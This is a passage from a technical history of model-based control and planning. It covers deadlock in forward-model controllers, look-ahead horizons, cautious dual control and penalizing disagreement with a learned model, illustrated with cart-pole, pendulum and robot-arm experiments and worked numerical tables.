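In another experiment the controller had to balance a pole on a cart without being given the velocities, which it had to infer from earlier positions. Before learning, the pole fell after about 25 time steps on average. The best results came when Schmidhuber used what he called a perfect model, taking the derivatives from the exact equations of the cart and pole instead of a learned network. Within a few hundred trials, some attempts lasted more than 1,000 steps, and favourable starting positions led to more than 3,000. The learned model was not the only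 obstacle, because the system failed to balance the pole indefinitely even with the exact equations.

### Why one pole balancer needed thousands of failures

Carlos Brody found a closely related problem while studying Jordan and Jacobs's pole balancer. The only feedback in their task was a signal that the pole had fallen too far or the cart had reached the end of its track. Their forward model therefore predicted z, the inverse of the time until failure, instead of the next state. z is 1 at failure, 1/2 one step earlier and 1/3 one step before that.

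To train such a model without waiting for the pole to fall, they used a temporal-difference method, which adjusts each prediction to agree with the next one. If failure is 1/z steps away now, it should be one step closer at the next time step. The target for the current prediction is therefore

1 / (1 + 1/ẑ(t+1))

and on failure it is 1. For example, if the next prediction is 1/9, the current one should be 1/10. The controller learned by backpropagation through this model, which lowered ẑ and so postponed the predicted failure.

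Jordan and Jacobs systematically tested 10,000 settings of the controller's weights, in a region that included all the solutions from their runs, and only 15 could balance the pole.

Most of their runs succeeded, but they needed between 5,000 and 30,000 trials. In *Fast Learning with Predictive Forward Models* (NIPS 1991), Brody found this surprisingly slow. Earlier methods tried random changes and followed the gradient only on average, while backpropagation through a model computes the gradient directly and should have been much faster.

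He traced the delay to the redundant input that Jordan and Jacobs had themselves noticed. The controller computes the action u from the state s, so every training example lies on the curve u = π(s), where π is the controller. As s changes along that curve, the prediction changes at the rate

∂ẑ/∂s + ∂ẑ/∂u · π′(s)

The data determine this sum but not ∂ẑ/∂u alone, which the controller needs. Brody stated that, for any number of variables, the gradients are reliable only along the surface on which the data lie, and that changing the action alone usually moves off that surface.

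### From a to d in the wrong direction

One objection is that the controller changes as it learns, so the model receives examples from many different controllers, and together these should cover more than a single curve. Brody replied with a figure that plots the real evaluation at one state against the action, where lower values are better. Four more curves, A to D, represent successive versions of the model, and each crosses the real curve at the current action.

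The controller starts at action a, where the model's curve A matches the real value but slopes the wrong way. It therefore moves to b, where the model predicts a lower value but the real value is higher. The model no longer receives examples from a, so it can fit the new data by raising its curve just enough to pass through the real value at b, and the resulting curve B may still slope the wrong way. The controller moves on to c and then to d. Curve D is flat where it crosses the real curve, so learning stops, far from the best action. Brody reported seeing networks "getting stuck" this way.

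A model with two parameters can reproduce the process. Suppose the real evaluation equals the action u, so lower actions are better, and the model is the line p + q · u. The line starts as 2 − u, which is correct at u = 1 but has the wrong slope. At each step, the action changes by −0.5 times the model's slope. Then p and q change by the smallest amount that makes the line fit the newest outcome.

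| Point | Action u | Predicted evaluation | Real evaluation | Model's slope after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| b | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | −0.54 |
| c | 1.77 | 1.36 | 1.77 | −0.36 |
| d | 1.95 | 1.70 | 1.95 | −0.26 |
| Limit | 2.57 | 2.57 | 2.57 | 0 |

The action ends at about 2.57, where the evaluation is more than twice as bad as at the start. Each refit makes the model's slope less wrong, but the steps shrink with the slope, so the model gets less and less new information and its slope reaches zero without becoming positive.

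The drift also depends on the model forgetting earlier examples. If the model had kept the example from a when it fitted b, the line through both points would have had the correct slope of 1, and the controller would have turned back at once. Jordan and Jacobs's model could not just keep its old targets, because they described how long the pole stayed up under earlier controllers.

### How deadlock differs from exploitation

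Schmidhuber and Brody wrote about deadlock and wrong gradients, and neither discussed exploitation. In model exploitation, the model overrates the chosen action, and trying that action reveals the error. In a deadlock, the model predicts the result of the chosen action correctly but is wrong about the alternatives, either because it underrates them or because its gradient doesn't show where they are. Comparing predictions with outcomes for the chosen action therefore won't reveal the error.

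Exploitation can also lead to deadlock. In the table, the move from a to b is exploitation on a small scale, because the model predicted an improvement to 0.50 but the real evaluation worsened to 1.50. Refitting removed each false prediction in turn, which ended in a deadlock where the model's prediction for the current action was correct and the controller no longer moved.

### A separate model of the world

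Adding noise to the actions breaks the redundancy. Jordan and Jacobs's task included random disturbances, which Brody describes as noise in the controller's output. He objected that noise makes control worse and prediction harder. A model that estimates the time until failure must allow for all the noise still to come, and learning the average can take a long time.

He instead divided the forward model into two networks. A world model f̂ predicts the next state s′ from the current state and action, and a second network V̂ estimates the evaluation from s′ alone. The derivative that the controller needs becomes

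∂ẑ/∂u = ∂V̂/∂s′ · ∂f̂/∂u

V̂ no longer takes the action as a redundant input. The world model f̂ still does take the action, but the next state depends only on the current state and action, regardless of which controller chose the action. Brody could therefore train f̂ beforehand on states and actions from the whole space, including combinations that no sensible controller would produce, and then freeze it. Only V̂ had to learn alongside the controller. Paul Werbos had independently proposed the same architecture, but without Brody's explanation of why the extra model was necessary.

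On Jordan and Jacobs's task, with the same simulation parameters, 8 of 11 networks learned to balance the pole, most of them within 100 to 300 failures. Brody reported a 50- to 100-fold speed-up. Training the world model took 200 seconds of simulated time, compared with about 400 seconds for the whole system, so it did not cancel the speed-up.

The other three networks never found a solution. Jordan and Jacobs had succeeded in 18 of 20 runs, so Brody's system, though much faster, may have been less reliable, but the samples are too small to tell. The experiment also changed two things at once, and part of the speed-up may have come from dividing the model, which, as Brody acknowledged, gave each network a simpler function to learn. A run in which the world model learned only from the controller's own actions would have separated the two effects.

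A hobby project, cybertronai's *flip-flop*, offers some informal support for his explanation. It re-implements Schmidhuber's memory task but trains the model on random actions because, according to its documentation, training only on the controller's actions left the gradient poorly calibrated for other actions. All ten runs succeeded, but the project also used a newer optimizer and limited the size of the updates, so the random actions are only part of the reason.

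Brody's remedy requires records that cover the full range of states and actions. He could start the simulated cart in any state. On a real machine, an engineer would need a device that could do the same, or would have to apply random actions over many trials, which Brody called "flailing". The cart and pole have four state variables and one action, so a grid with ten values for each has 100,000 cells. For a machine with twelve state variables and four actions, the grid would have 10¹⁶ cells. Brody admitted that training the world model becomes harder as the number of variables grows. He added that the other methods in his paper also have to explore the whole state space to guarantee the best controller.

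Random actions can leave gaps in the model's training data even on the small task. In cybertronai's *pole-balance-non-markov*, a companion project without velocity inputs, a controller trained through a model learned from random actions stalled at about 150 steps, because it drove the cart into states that those actions had rarely reached. The author got further by alternating between training the model and training the controller, adding records of the controller's own runs to the data each time. At the default settings, however, only one of ten runs reached 1,000 steps.

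### The same fault in later critics

Many later methods contain a network much like Jordan and Jacobs's forward model. In an actor-critic method, this network is the critic, which estimates the total future reward from a state and an action. The controller, called the actor, learns from those estimates. In the deterministic version, the actor follows the gradient of the critic's estimate with respect to the action, changing its action in the direction that raises the estimate. Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, point out that the usual training makes the critic's values accurate but does not explicitly constrain this gradient.

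They illustrate the fault with a single state and actions between −1 and 1, where only actions in a narrow band around 0.5 earn a reward. A standard critic learned an irregular curve with noisy gradients. Better accuracy alone would not help the actor, because even a perfect critic would be flat almost everywhere. Na and Lee instead define a state's value as the average of the action values over random deviations from the actor's chosen action. This average changes smoothly with the chosen action even if the reward jumps. They estimate its gradient from the critic's values at nearby actions, without differentiating the critic. Their method was competitive with the usual one on standard control tasks, and it did better on most versions of those tasks with rewards in discrete steps.

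D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, kept the derivative and tried to make it accurate. They proved that the error in the actor's gradient is at most

L/(1 − γ) · E‖∇ₐ(Q − Q̂)‖

where Q is the true value, Q̂ is the critic's estimate, ∇ₐ is the derivative with respect to the action, and E is the average over the states that the actor visits. L limits how strongly the actor's output responds to its parameters, and γ, a number below 1, is the weight of a reward one step later. The bound contains the error in the critic's slope and not the error in its value.

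To train the slope, they needed to know how the action affects the next state. Like Brody, they obtained this by differentiating a separately learned model of the dynamics. Unlike Brody, they compared their algorithm with a version that differed only in training the critic on values alone. Over the first 100,000 steps of several simulated control tasks, the version with slope training learned at least as fast on every task. Training on slopes alone did not work because the critic tended to get trapped in degenerate solutions. D'Oro and Jaśkowski therefore kept the ordinary value error as a second term with a weight of 0.2.

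## Thrun, Möller and Linden's planner: a look-ahead matched to the model

At the same 1990 NIPS conference where Schmidhuber described deadlock, Thrun, Möller and Linden presented *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*. Their planner uses the model to work out each action afresh instead of relying on a trained controller.

Thrun, Möller and Linden had three complaints about trained controllers. A controller learns from the model, so it always lags behind what the model has learned. It stores one action for each state, so a new objective requires a lot of retraining. And because the controller doesn't look ahead, the model has to predict long-term outcomes, as Jordan and Jacobs's model did by predicting how soon the pole would fall. A planner's model only has to predict the next state and reward, because the planner can chain these predictions together.

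### Gradient descent on a plan

A plan is a list of N actions. At each time step, the method works as follows:

1. The program feeds the current state and the plan's first action into the model, which predicts the next state and its reward.
2. It feeds the predicted state and the second action into another copy of the model, and continues in this way until it has N predicted rewards.
3. It compares these rewards with the desired ones and computes how the total error depends on each of the N actions.
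4. It changes all N actions slightly to reduce the error, then returns to the first operation. It stops when the plan no longer changes or after a fixed number of iterations.
5. The machine performs only the first action. The program observes the real result, adjusts the model to predict it better, and plans again from the new state.

The error in the third operation is

E = ½ · Σ g(τ) · (r\* − r̂(τ))²

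where the sum runs over the steps τ = 1 to N, r̂(τ) is the predicted reward, r\* is the desired reward (usually 1), and g(τ) sets how much each step counts. During planning the model's weights stay fixed and only the actions change.

Model predictive control is the engineering term for planning ahead, acting briefly and then replanning. Chemical plants and oil refineries already used it, mostly with linear models. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) and *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) use it to control robots with large learned models. Both search for a new action sequence at every time step, though with the cross-entropy method instead of gradients.

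Gradient descent needs an initial plan. After the machine performs a plan's first action, the remaining N − 1 actions are a good start for the next plan, which needs only one new action. Thrun and colleagues trained an "experience network" to supply that action by predicting, from the current state, what the planner will eventually choose. The network resembles a controller, but the planner still improves its proposals before the machine acts. If the network lags behind the model, the planner starts from a worse plan, and as the network improves, the planner needs fewer iterations. However, the network also learns the planner's mistakes, so if the planner settles on an action whose value the model overestimates, the network will learn to propose that action.

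### When to stop looking ahead

The planner needs a value for N. Thrun and colleagues argued that it makes little sense to look far ahead with an inaccurate model. As a rule of thumb for varying the length of the plan, they proposed that the planner stop at the step where the model's current error on its training data exceeds the effect of the plan's first action on the prediction. This makes sense because the machine will perform only the first action, and a prediction that hardly depends on that action can't help to choose it, especially if the model's error is larger than the action's effect.

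Applying the rule takes almost no extra computation. As the program computes each prediction, it can also compute that prediction's derivative with respect to every earlier action. This gives the first action's effect at each step, so the program can stop there without first computing a longer chain.

In this made-up example, a model predicts the position of each of two machines with an error of 0.04 m per step, always in the same direction. One unit of action moves the next position by 0.10 m. The first machine is damped, so 70 percent of any displacement remains after each step. The second is unstable, so any displacement grows by 30 percent per step.

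| Steps ahead | Damped: accumulated error (m) | Damped: effect of first action (m) | Unstable: accumulated error (m) | Unstable: effect of first action (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.092 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.088 | 0.049 | 0.160 | 0.169 |
| 4 | 0.101 | 0.034 | 0.247 | 0.220 |
| 5 | 0.111 | 0.024 | 0.362 | 0.286 |

On the damped machine, the rule stops at the fourth step, where the effect (0.034 m) is smaller than the one-step error (0.04 m), so the plan covers three steps. A rule that used the accumulated error would keep only two steps, because that error already exceeds the effect at the third.

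The rule never stops the planner on the unstable machine, because the first action's effect grows with every step while the one-step error stays at 0.04 m. From the fourth step on, the accumulated error is larger than the effect, but the rule doesn't include accumulated error. The rule therefore fails on the kind of machine where errors compound fastest.

The rule also compares an error in metres with an effect in metres per unit of action. Halving the unit of action would halve every effect, and the rule would then stop at the second step on the damped machine.

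The accumulated errors in the table equal the earlier worst-case limit for compounding errors, with L = 0.7 and L = 1.3. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that this limit holds if the one-step error stays below ε at every state and action the rollout visits. A low average error on training data does not guarantee this. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) avoids compounding by training a model to predict the state K steps ahead directly, but this function can become harder to learn as K grows.

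### The rolling ball

Thrun and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated robot arm that had to approach a rolling ball. A camera system measured the hand's position and angle and the ball's current position. The actions were changes in the joint angles. The part of the model that predicted the ball was recurrent, like Schmidhuber's networks, so that it could infer the ball's direction.

The reward depended on the distance between hand and ball. An arm that reduced this distance as much as possible at every step would trail behind the ball. With a look-ahead of four steps and nine iterations of gradient descent per plan, the arm took a shortcut to where the ball was going.

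To get this behaviour, Thrun and colleagues set g(τ) = 1.3^τ, so the fourth predicted distance counted about 2.2 times as much as the first. They called this weighting crucial, even though it gave the most influence to the prediction with the most accumulated error.

Thrun and colleagues then changed the objective so that the hand had to approach the ball from above. They retrained neither network, but doubled the number of iterations because the experience network's proposals still suited the old task. The simulated arm approached from above, and they reported similar results from a first trial on a real arm. They showed drawings of the simulated paths but gave no success rates or distances.

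### The pole and the smoothed network

Their other test was Charles Anderson's pole-balancing task, where the only feedback is again a failure signal. *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations* (Anderson, 1987) describes a version in which an attempt fails when the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 m from the centre of its track.

Such a reward is difficult for gradient descent because it stays constant until failure, so the better the model learns it, the closer the gradient comes to zero. Thrun and colleagues solved this by training another network on the same data with weight decay, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small and its output smooth. They took the predictions from the accurate network and the gradients from the smoothed one.

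Suppose, as a made-up example, that the accurate network's output for a pole at angle θ is 1/(1 + e^(5(θ − 12))), which drops from almost 1 to almost 0 around 12 degrees. At 8 degrees the output is practically 1, as it should be, but its slope is only about 0.00000001 per degree. Replacing 5 with 0.5 lowers the output at 8 degrees to 0.88, which is a worse prediction, but steepens the slope to about 0.05 per degree, enough to guide the planner toward straightening the pole.

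With a look-ahead of four steps, the planner balanced the pole for more than 20,000 steps from most random starting positions. When the cart was moved at random, the pole fell after about ten steps. If Thrun and colleagues used Anderson's time step of 0.02 seconds, 20,000 steps is almost seven minutes, and the planner planned only 0.08 seconds ahead.

A cart moving at 1 m per second covers 8 cm in that time, so a planner with the exact failure signal would detect the end of the track only when the cart was within 8 cm of it. The smoothed network's output begins to change much earlier, so the short look-ahead may have been enough only because smoothing gave the planner some information about failures beyond the horizon.

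The experiment also does not show whether the model reduced the number of trials needed, because Thrun and colleagues did not report how many failures their system had. Anderson's own system, which had no model of the cart, reached an average of 120,000 steps per attempt after about 8,000 failures per run.

### What replanning can correct

Replanning keeps prediction errors from accumulating in the machine's behaviour. On the damped machine in the table, a model predicting four steps without an observation would be wrong by 0.101 m. If the machine performs one action and then observes its position, the next plan starts from the true position, without the old error. Because the planner also updates the model after every action, it can learn from a bad prediction before repeating it.

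This works only if the machine can recover from the action. The planner can detect that a push was too strong only after the pole has begun to fall, and from some positions no later push can stop the fall. If the model learns slowly, the planner may also repeat the mistake many times, because each new plan relies on the same wrong prediction.

Agrawal and colleagues' experiments suggest that replanning isn't enough when the planner follows a bad gradient. With the same unmodified model, the cross-entropy method beat gradient-based planning by 16, 2 and 24 percentage points on the three tasks. Both methods replanned as they went, so the gap came from how they searched for actions.

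An optimizer can exploit its model's errors even when it plans only one step ahead, as it did in the earlier example with one action. Linden (1992), in the Usenet post *Re: Network Inversion*, traces the planner back to "inversion", changing a network's inputs by gradient descent until it gives a desired output. Before the planner existed, he and Jörg Kindermann had found that inversion easily produces counterexamples, inputs that a network classifies wrongly. A planner applies the same procedure to a model's actions, so it can find actions whose results the model predicts wrongly.

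In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case of a planner exploiting errors in a model that predicts image features. Their planner adjusts the intermediate states as well as the actions. From a state far from the goal, gradient descent could find an almost identical state from which the model predicted reaching the goal in one step without any action. Blocking the gradient with respect to the states raised the success rate on one task from 46.6 to 59.0 percent. Thrun and colleagues' planner changes only the actions, so it can't exploit this error, but it can still exploit errors in how the model responds to actions.

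A planner with a short horizon can't take later rewards into account. If a path gives good rewards for four steps and leads to a crash on the sixth, a four-step planner will take it. Thrun and colleagues acknowledged this limit and noted that it also applies to plans of variable length, since every plan has to end somewhere. They also warned that gradient descent can get stuck in local minima.

Longer plans are harder to optimize even when model errors don't matter. Psenka and colleagues counted a plan as successful if it reached the goal in the model itself. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, the success rate of plain gradient descent fell from 99.2 percent at a horizon of 10 steps to 51.0 percent at 40 and 6.4 percent at 80. The longer-horizon tasks were also harder, so plan length didn't cause all of the decline.

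Thrun and colleagues proposed the variable-length rule but reported no test of it. They used a look-ahead of four in both experiments and reported no comparison of fixed with variable plans, or of predicted with actual rewards. The experiments show that short plans were enough for two tasks, but not how much exploitation the rule would have prevented.

### An error estimate for each region

The rule uses a single figure for the model's error, although a model can be accurate in one place and wrong in another. In a follow-up paper, *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, Thrun and Möller trained a separate network to estimate the model's error for each state and action. This network, the "competence map", was much like the one behind Schmidhuber's curiosity reward. After every action, they trained it on the error the model had just made. They also trained it on a few random state-action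 pairs with the largest possible error as the target, so its estimate slowly rose in places the robot hadn't visited for a while.

Thrun, Möller and Linden tested their planner on a simulated robot that had to get around an obstacle by either of two equally good routes. A planner that only pursued the goal crashed in about 11,000 of 15,000 runs and found one of the routes, and its model was accurate only along that route. A planner that also sought out places where its model's estimated error was high crashed about 4,000 times and found both routes, and its model was more accurate.

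Thrun and Möller used these estimates to attract the robot to uncertain places, but a planner can also use such estimates to end a rollout before it reaches those places. For robots that handle moving objects, *Intercepting the Future* (2026) draws several predictions for each step and stops looking ahead when they differ too much, or after ten steps. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) sets no fixed limit and uses only uncertainty to decide when to stop, so its rollouts can stay long where the model is reliable, unlike the uniformly short rollouts that became common in deep reinforcement learning around 2019.

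Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, directly compared fixed and variable rollout lengths for training a model, not for planning with it. Their model of a four-legged robot had five output branches, and each variable-length rollout stopped when the branches disagreed too much. Compared with fixed rollouts of 32 steps, these rollouts needed 72 percent less computation and reduced the model's error over 160 steps from 0.429 to 0.389. Fixed rollouts of eight steps also took little computation, but the error over 160 steps was 0.458.

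The result depended on how they measured uncertainty. They also tried dropout, randomly switching off parts of a single network and measuring how much its predictions varied. With this method, the rollout length adapted clearly only at a dropout rate of 0.8. At rates of 0.1 and 0.4, most rollouts stopped at the minimum of four steps.

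## Schneider's cart-pole and Atkeson's pendulum: plans built on model error

A planner can use an estimate of its model's error to penalize actions, as well as to decide when to stop looking ahead. The penalty makes it reject a plan that looks slightly better but depends on a doubtful prediction. Schneider planned this way for a simulated cart and pole in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (NIPS 1996). In *Nonparametric Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (NIPS 1997), Atkeson let the planner of a real robot arm depart from its model, but penalized it for doing so.

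Schneider had in mind factories where a production line has always run conservatively, so its records cover only a small range of operation. The managers want the line to respond faster, which would take it outside that range, but they can't risk losing much production while a controller learns how.

### Trust, caution and probing

Schneider borrowed from dual control, a part of control theory about systems that the controller must learn about while running them. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, who credit the underlying idea to an earlier theorist, Feldbaum, split the expected cost of an action into three terms:

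J = J_D + J_C + J_P

The deterministic term J_D is the cost if the current model were exact. The caution term J_C is the extra cost due to current uncertainty about the system. The probing term J_P is the cost of the uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes later decisions, so an informative action lowers it. Engineers use the term certainty equivalence for minimizing J_D alone, which treats the model as the real system.

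In their example, a controller has two steps in which to hold a state x near zero against a constant push:

x(k+1) = 0.7 · x(k) + b · u(k) + 3.5 + noise

The controller knows everything except b, the effect of its action. Its estimate of b is −0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so even the sign is uncertain. The deterministic term is lowest when the first action, u, is 2.53. The caution term rises with u, because multiplying a larger action by an uncertain b makes the next state more uncertain. The probing term falls with u, because a larger action reveals more about b. The sum of the three terms is lowest when u is 1.33.

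Bar-Shalom and Tse then simulated each choice 10,000 times. The average cost was 18.16 for the certainty-equivalent action and 17.35 for the dual controller's action. The best possible first action, 1.63, had a cost of 17.23. The dual controller approximates the three terms, and in one of Bar-Shalom and Tse's seven cases it did slightly worse than certainty equivalence.

### Predictions from nearby records

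A cautious planner needs a model that comes with an estimate of its own uncertainty. Schneider used a form of locally weighted regression, a method that Atkeson, Moore and Schaal (1997), in *Locally Weighted Learning for Control*, explain in a survey of their robots. The program stores every record of a state, an action and the result. To make a prediction for a new state and action, it gives each record a weight that falls with its distance d from them:

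weight = exp(−d²/K)

The program then fits a linear function to the weighted records, computes the prediction, and discards the function. With K = 1, a record at a distance of 0.5 has a weight of 0.78, one at 1 has a weight of 0.37, and one at 3 has a weight of 0.0001. Because the program keeps all its records, it avoids the forgetting that Schmidhuber described.

One of the robots in the survey learned billiards with such a model. It chose shots that the model predicted would sink the ball, and within 100 shots it was sinking 75 percent of them. When the model wrongly predicted success, the robot missed one shot, and the record of that miss corrected the prediction. Optimizing against a wrong model does little harm when mistakes are this minor and each shot starts afresh.

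Moore and Schneider had developed the Bayesian version in *Memory-based Stochastic Optimization* for experiments that are expensive to run. It combines the records with a vague prior assumption about the local function and returns a probability distribution instead of a single prediction. The distribution is narrow near many records and wide far from all of them, where only the prior determines it. Schneider thought it at least as important for a model to show high uncertainty where it has no data as to predict well where it has plenty. Later methods get similar uncertainty estimates from ensembles or from Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach an error bar to each prediction.

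### A plan that trusted 50 data points

Schneider's cart had to carry an upright pole to a target position as quickly as possible without ever dropping it, even while the controller was still learning. Each step added a penalty equal to the sum of the squares of the cart's distance from the target, its speed, the pole's angle and the pole's angular speed, plus a small penalty for force. Dropping the pole added a penalty of 1,000,000.

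Schneider first collected 20 data points by applying small random forces near the balanced position. A linear controller built from these data balanced the pole and could bring the cart to the target from 10 units away, although the cart passed the target several times before stopping. The controller crashed when the cart started farther out. He then ran this controller from one unit away, with noise added to its forces, and recorded 50 data points for the locally weighted model.

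To plan with the model, he used dynamic programming on a grid. For each grid point, the program computes V, the lowest total cost of finishing the task from there. It starts with a rough guess and repeats the update

V(s) ← min over u of [ c(s, u) + V(f̂(s, u)) ]

until V stops changing. Here c(s, u) is the cost of one step and f̂ is the model. The grid had 9,801 points, and the program considered 15 forces at each, so it needed about 147,000 predictions from a model built on 50 data points.

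The resulting controller moved the cart safely from a distance of 12 but crashed from farther away. Long trips favor hard acceleration, which makes the pole lean and swing more than it did in the data. Schneider found that the best path in the model strayed far from the data in these two variables, the pole's angle and angular speed. Because the penalty for a fall was a million, the planner would have avoided paths on which the model predicted one, so the model must have falsely predicted that the pole would stay up. Schneider called it disappointing that the more flexible model had gained so little over the linear controller.

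### Averaging over what might happen

The cautious version changes one term in the update:

V(s) ← min over u of [ c(s, u) + E V(s′) ]

Here E is the average over the next states s′, weighted by their probabilities under the model. If the predicted distribution is much narrower than the grid spacing, the program uses the old update. Otherwise it averages V over all the grid points the distribution reaches and counts any probability beyond the edge of the grid as a failure.

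The controller is cautious because a fall adds far more cost than a fast run can save, not because the formula penalises uncertainty itself. Suppose a fast manoeuvre has a cost of 5,000 if it succeeds and 1,000,000 if it drops the pole, while a slow, safe one has a cost of 12,000. If the model leaves a 1 percent chance that the fast one drops the pole, its expected cost is 0.99 · 5,000 + 0.01 · 1,000,000 = 14,950, and the planner chooses the slow one. If new data improve the model and reduce that chance to 0.1 percent, the expected cost falls to 5,995 and the planner switches to the fast one.

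Schneider started the cart at a distance of 17, ran the controller, added the new data to the model and planned again.

| Controller | Data points | Cost from a distance of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20 | Crash |
| Planning that trusts the model | 50 | Crash |
| Cautious planning, first run | 50 | 12,393 |
| Cautious planning, second run | 221 | 7,114 |
| Cautious planning, third run | 272 | 6,270 |

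The cart never dropped the pole. On the first run, the controller kept the pole within 0.13 radians (about 7 degrees) of upright and let the cart overshoot the target considerably instead of braking hard. Each later run was more aggressive, but Schneider saw no significant improvement after the third.

Comparing the second and third rows is a fair test of caution, because both planners used the same 50 data points and the same kind of model. The evidence for safety is weaker, since it consists of three simulated runs from one starting position. Also, far from the data, the width of the predictions depended mostly on the prior Schneider chose. If the prior had been too narrow, the cautious planner could have made the same mistake as the other planner.

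The averaging also treats the model's error at each step as an independent random draw. Schneider admitted that this is wrong when a smooth model describes a smooth system. The cart moves only a little in one step, so the model's error at the next step is nearly the same.

Ignoring this correlation can make a plan look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Suppose each step adds a position error with a standard deviation of 0.01. After 25 steps, independent errors partly cancel and give a standard deviation of 0.05, but identical errors add up to 0.25, so the method underestimates slow drift. It can also overestimate the risk of a fall. If each prediction has a 1 percent chance of being wrong enough to drop the pole, the chance of a fall over 25 independent steps is 22 percent, but it is only 1 percent if a single error applies to all the steps.

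### When caution stops the learning

A controller can also be too cautious to learn. Suppose an action u has the outcome z = b · u, the target is z\*, and the controller's estimate of b is b̂ with variance p. The expected squared miss is

E(z\* − bu)² = (z\* − b̂u)² + p · u²

and the action that minimizes it is

u = (z\*/b̂) · b̂²/(b̂² + p)

The first factor is the certainty-equivalent action, and the second shrinks it. With b̂ = 1 and p = 0.25, the controller takes 80 percent of the certainty-equivalent action. With b̂ = 0.1 and the same variance, it takes only 4 percent. Such a small action gives almost no information about b, so the estimate stays poor and the next action is also small.

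Control engineers had a name for this by 1971, when Wittenmark published the report *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*. If b also drifts over time, the uncertainty grows while the controller holds back, an outcome much like Schmidhuber's deadlock. DTU Compute's lecture slides, *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025), therefore recommend cautious controllers only for systems whose parameters are constant or nearly so.

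Dual control remedies this by probing. In another of Bar-Shalom and Tse's cases, the estimate of b was zero. By that estimate, an action would have no effect on average and would only add uncertainty. The certainty-equivalence controller chose u = 0, as did one that allowed for the uncertainty but did not plan to reduce it, and their average cost was 24.1. The dual controller chose u = 2.40 and learned something about b before its second action, which reduced the average cost to 18.7.

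Schneider left out probing to restrain exploration. His task made turn-off unlikely, since even a cautious controller had to move the cart 17 units, and the first run added 171 data points. But he did not compare the final cost of 6,270 with the cost achieved by a planner that knew the true equations. The improvement may have stopped because the controller was close to optimal, or because its caution kept it from collecting data it still needed. He also expected simpler and more aggressive methods to do better on tasks with no disaster to avoid.

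A juggling robot in Atkeson and colleagues' survey, built to bat a stick back and forth between two hand-held sticks, combined restrained control with steady exploration. An early version of the controller tried to correct the whole error with each hit. This required large commands, which tended to send the stick flying in a random direction, and the robot learned nothing from those hits.

In a later version, the robot repeated a clumsy hit, with small random variations, until the model's confidence near that hit passed a threshold. It then shifted its target a little towards the intended hit, stopped when the confidence fell too low, and collected more data there. This produced a narrow trail of well-explored states and actions that led to the goal. In its best run, the robot made more than 2,000 consecutive hits in about fifteen minutes.

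### Atkeson's robot arm

Atkeson's robot could fail at its task without damage. The robot, a hydraulic arm with seven joints, had to swing up a pendulum hinged to its hand and keep it balanced upright. It first used two cameras to watch a person do this, then copied the person's hand movement. The pendulum did not get even halfway up, because the arm and the pendulum responded differently for the robot than for the person.

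The robot therefore needed a plan of its own. Atkeson used data from its attempts to build a locally weighted model that predicted how the pendulum would respond to the hand. He first tried differential dynamic programming, which improves a trajectory in two passes. The forward pass runs the current controller in the model to produce a trajectory. The backward pass works from the end of that trajectory to the start, using the model's derivatives to compute how the cost depends on each state and, from that, how to change the actions.

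This planner worked when the model was a set of idealized equations with constants fitted to the data, but it did not work at all with the locally weighted model. Atkeson described three difficulties. The planner needed a starting trajectory that was consistent with the model, which was hard to find. The forward pass often diverged, because the errors compounded or the current controller failed to stabilize an unstable system. The derivatives in the backward pass were often quite inaccurate early in learning.

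The general reason, he wrote, is that "planners amplify modeling error". They do this in two ways. A planner searches for the plan with the best predicted score, so it exploits any model error that improves that score. Some planners also use the model's derivatives, which amplify any noise in the model, as in the earlier example of a small, fast ripple added to a perfect model.

More data would have reduced the errors, but a robot makes few trials. Atkeson calculated that a full model of how the arm responds to its commands would have 21 inputs, even if it left out the behaviour of the motors. The trials would not provide enough data to fit such a model accurately, even near a successful movement. Models were attractive because they let a robot learn quickly, and waiting for an accurate one would have lost that advantage.

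### Paying to disobey the model

Atkeson's remedy was to plan the states and the actions as separate quantities. Ordinarily a planner chooses the actions, and the model determines the states. In his version the planner chooses both and pays for every disagreement with the model:

C = Σ [ c(s_k, u_k) + λ · |s_(k+1) − f̂(s_k, u_k)|² ]

The sum runs over the time steps k. The first term is the ordinary cost of a step, and the second is the squared difference between the next planned state and the model's prediction, multiplied by a penalty λ. A very large λ forces the plan to follow the model almost exactly, while λ = 0 removes the model's influence.

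A made-up one-step example shows how disobedience can help. The goal is to bring a state to 10 with a push u, and the cost is the squared distance from 10 plus u². The model is accurate for no push and for a gentle push, but badly wrong for a hard one.

| Push u | Predicted state | Real state | Planned cost, λ = 0 | Planned cost, λ = 1 | Planned cost, exact obedience | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
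| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 53 |

A planner that treats the model's predictions as exact chooses the hard push, because a false prediction makes it look slightly better. With λ = 1, the planner chooses the gentle push, which is actually the best of the three options, and with λ = 0 it chooses not to push.

The planner can always pick the planned state that makes the total cost lowest. For a given push, the lowest total is

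λ/(1 + λ) · (10 − f̂(u))² + u²

so the penalty method multiplies the predicted miss by a number below 1 and leaves the cost of the push as it was. A small predicted gain no longer justifies a large extra effort. In this example any λ between about 0.011 and 3 leads to the gentle push.

Disobedience protects against a model error only when exploiting that error requires a heavily penalized action. If the false prediction had been for a push of 0.5, which is penalized less than the gentle push, the planner would have chosen that push at almost any λ.

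### The third attempt

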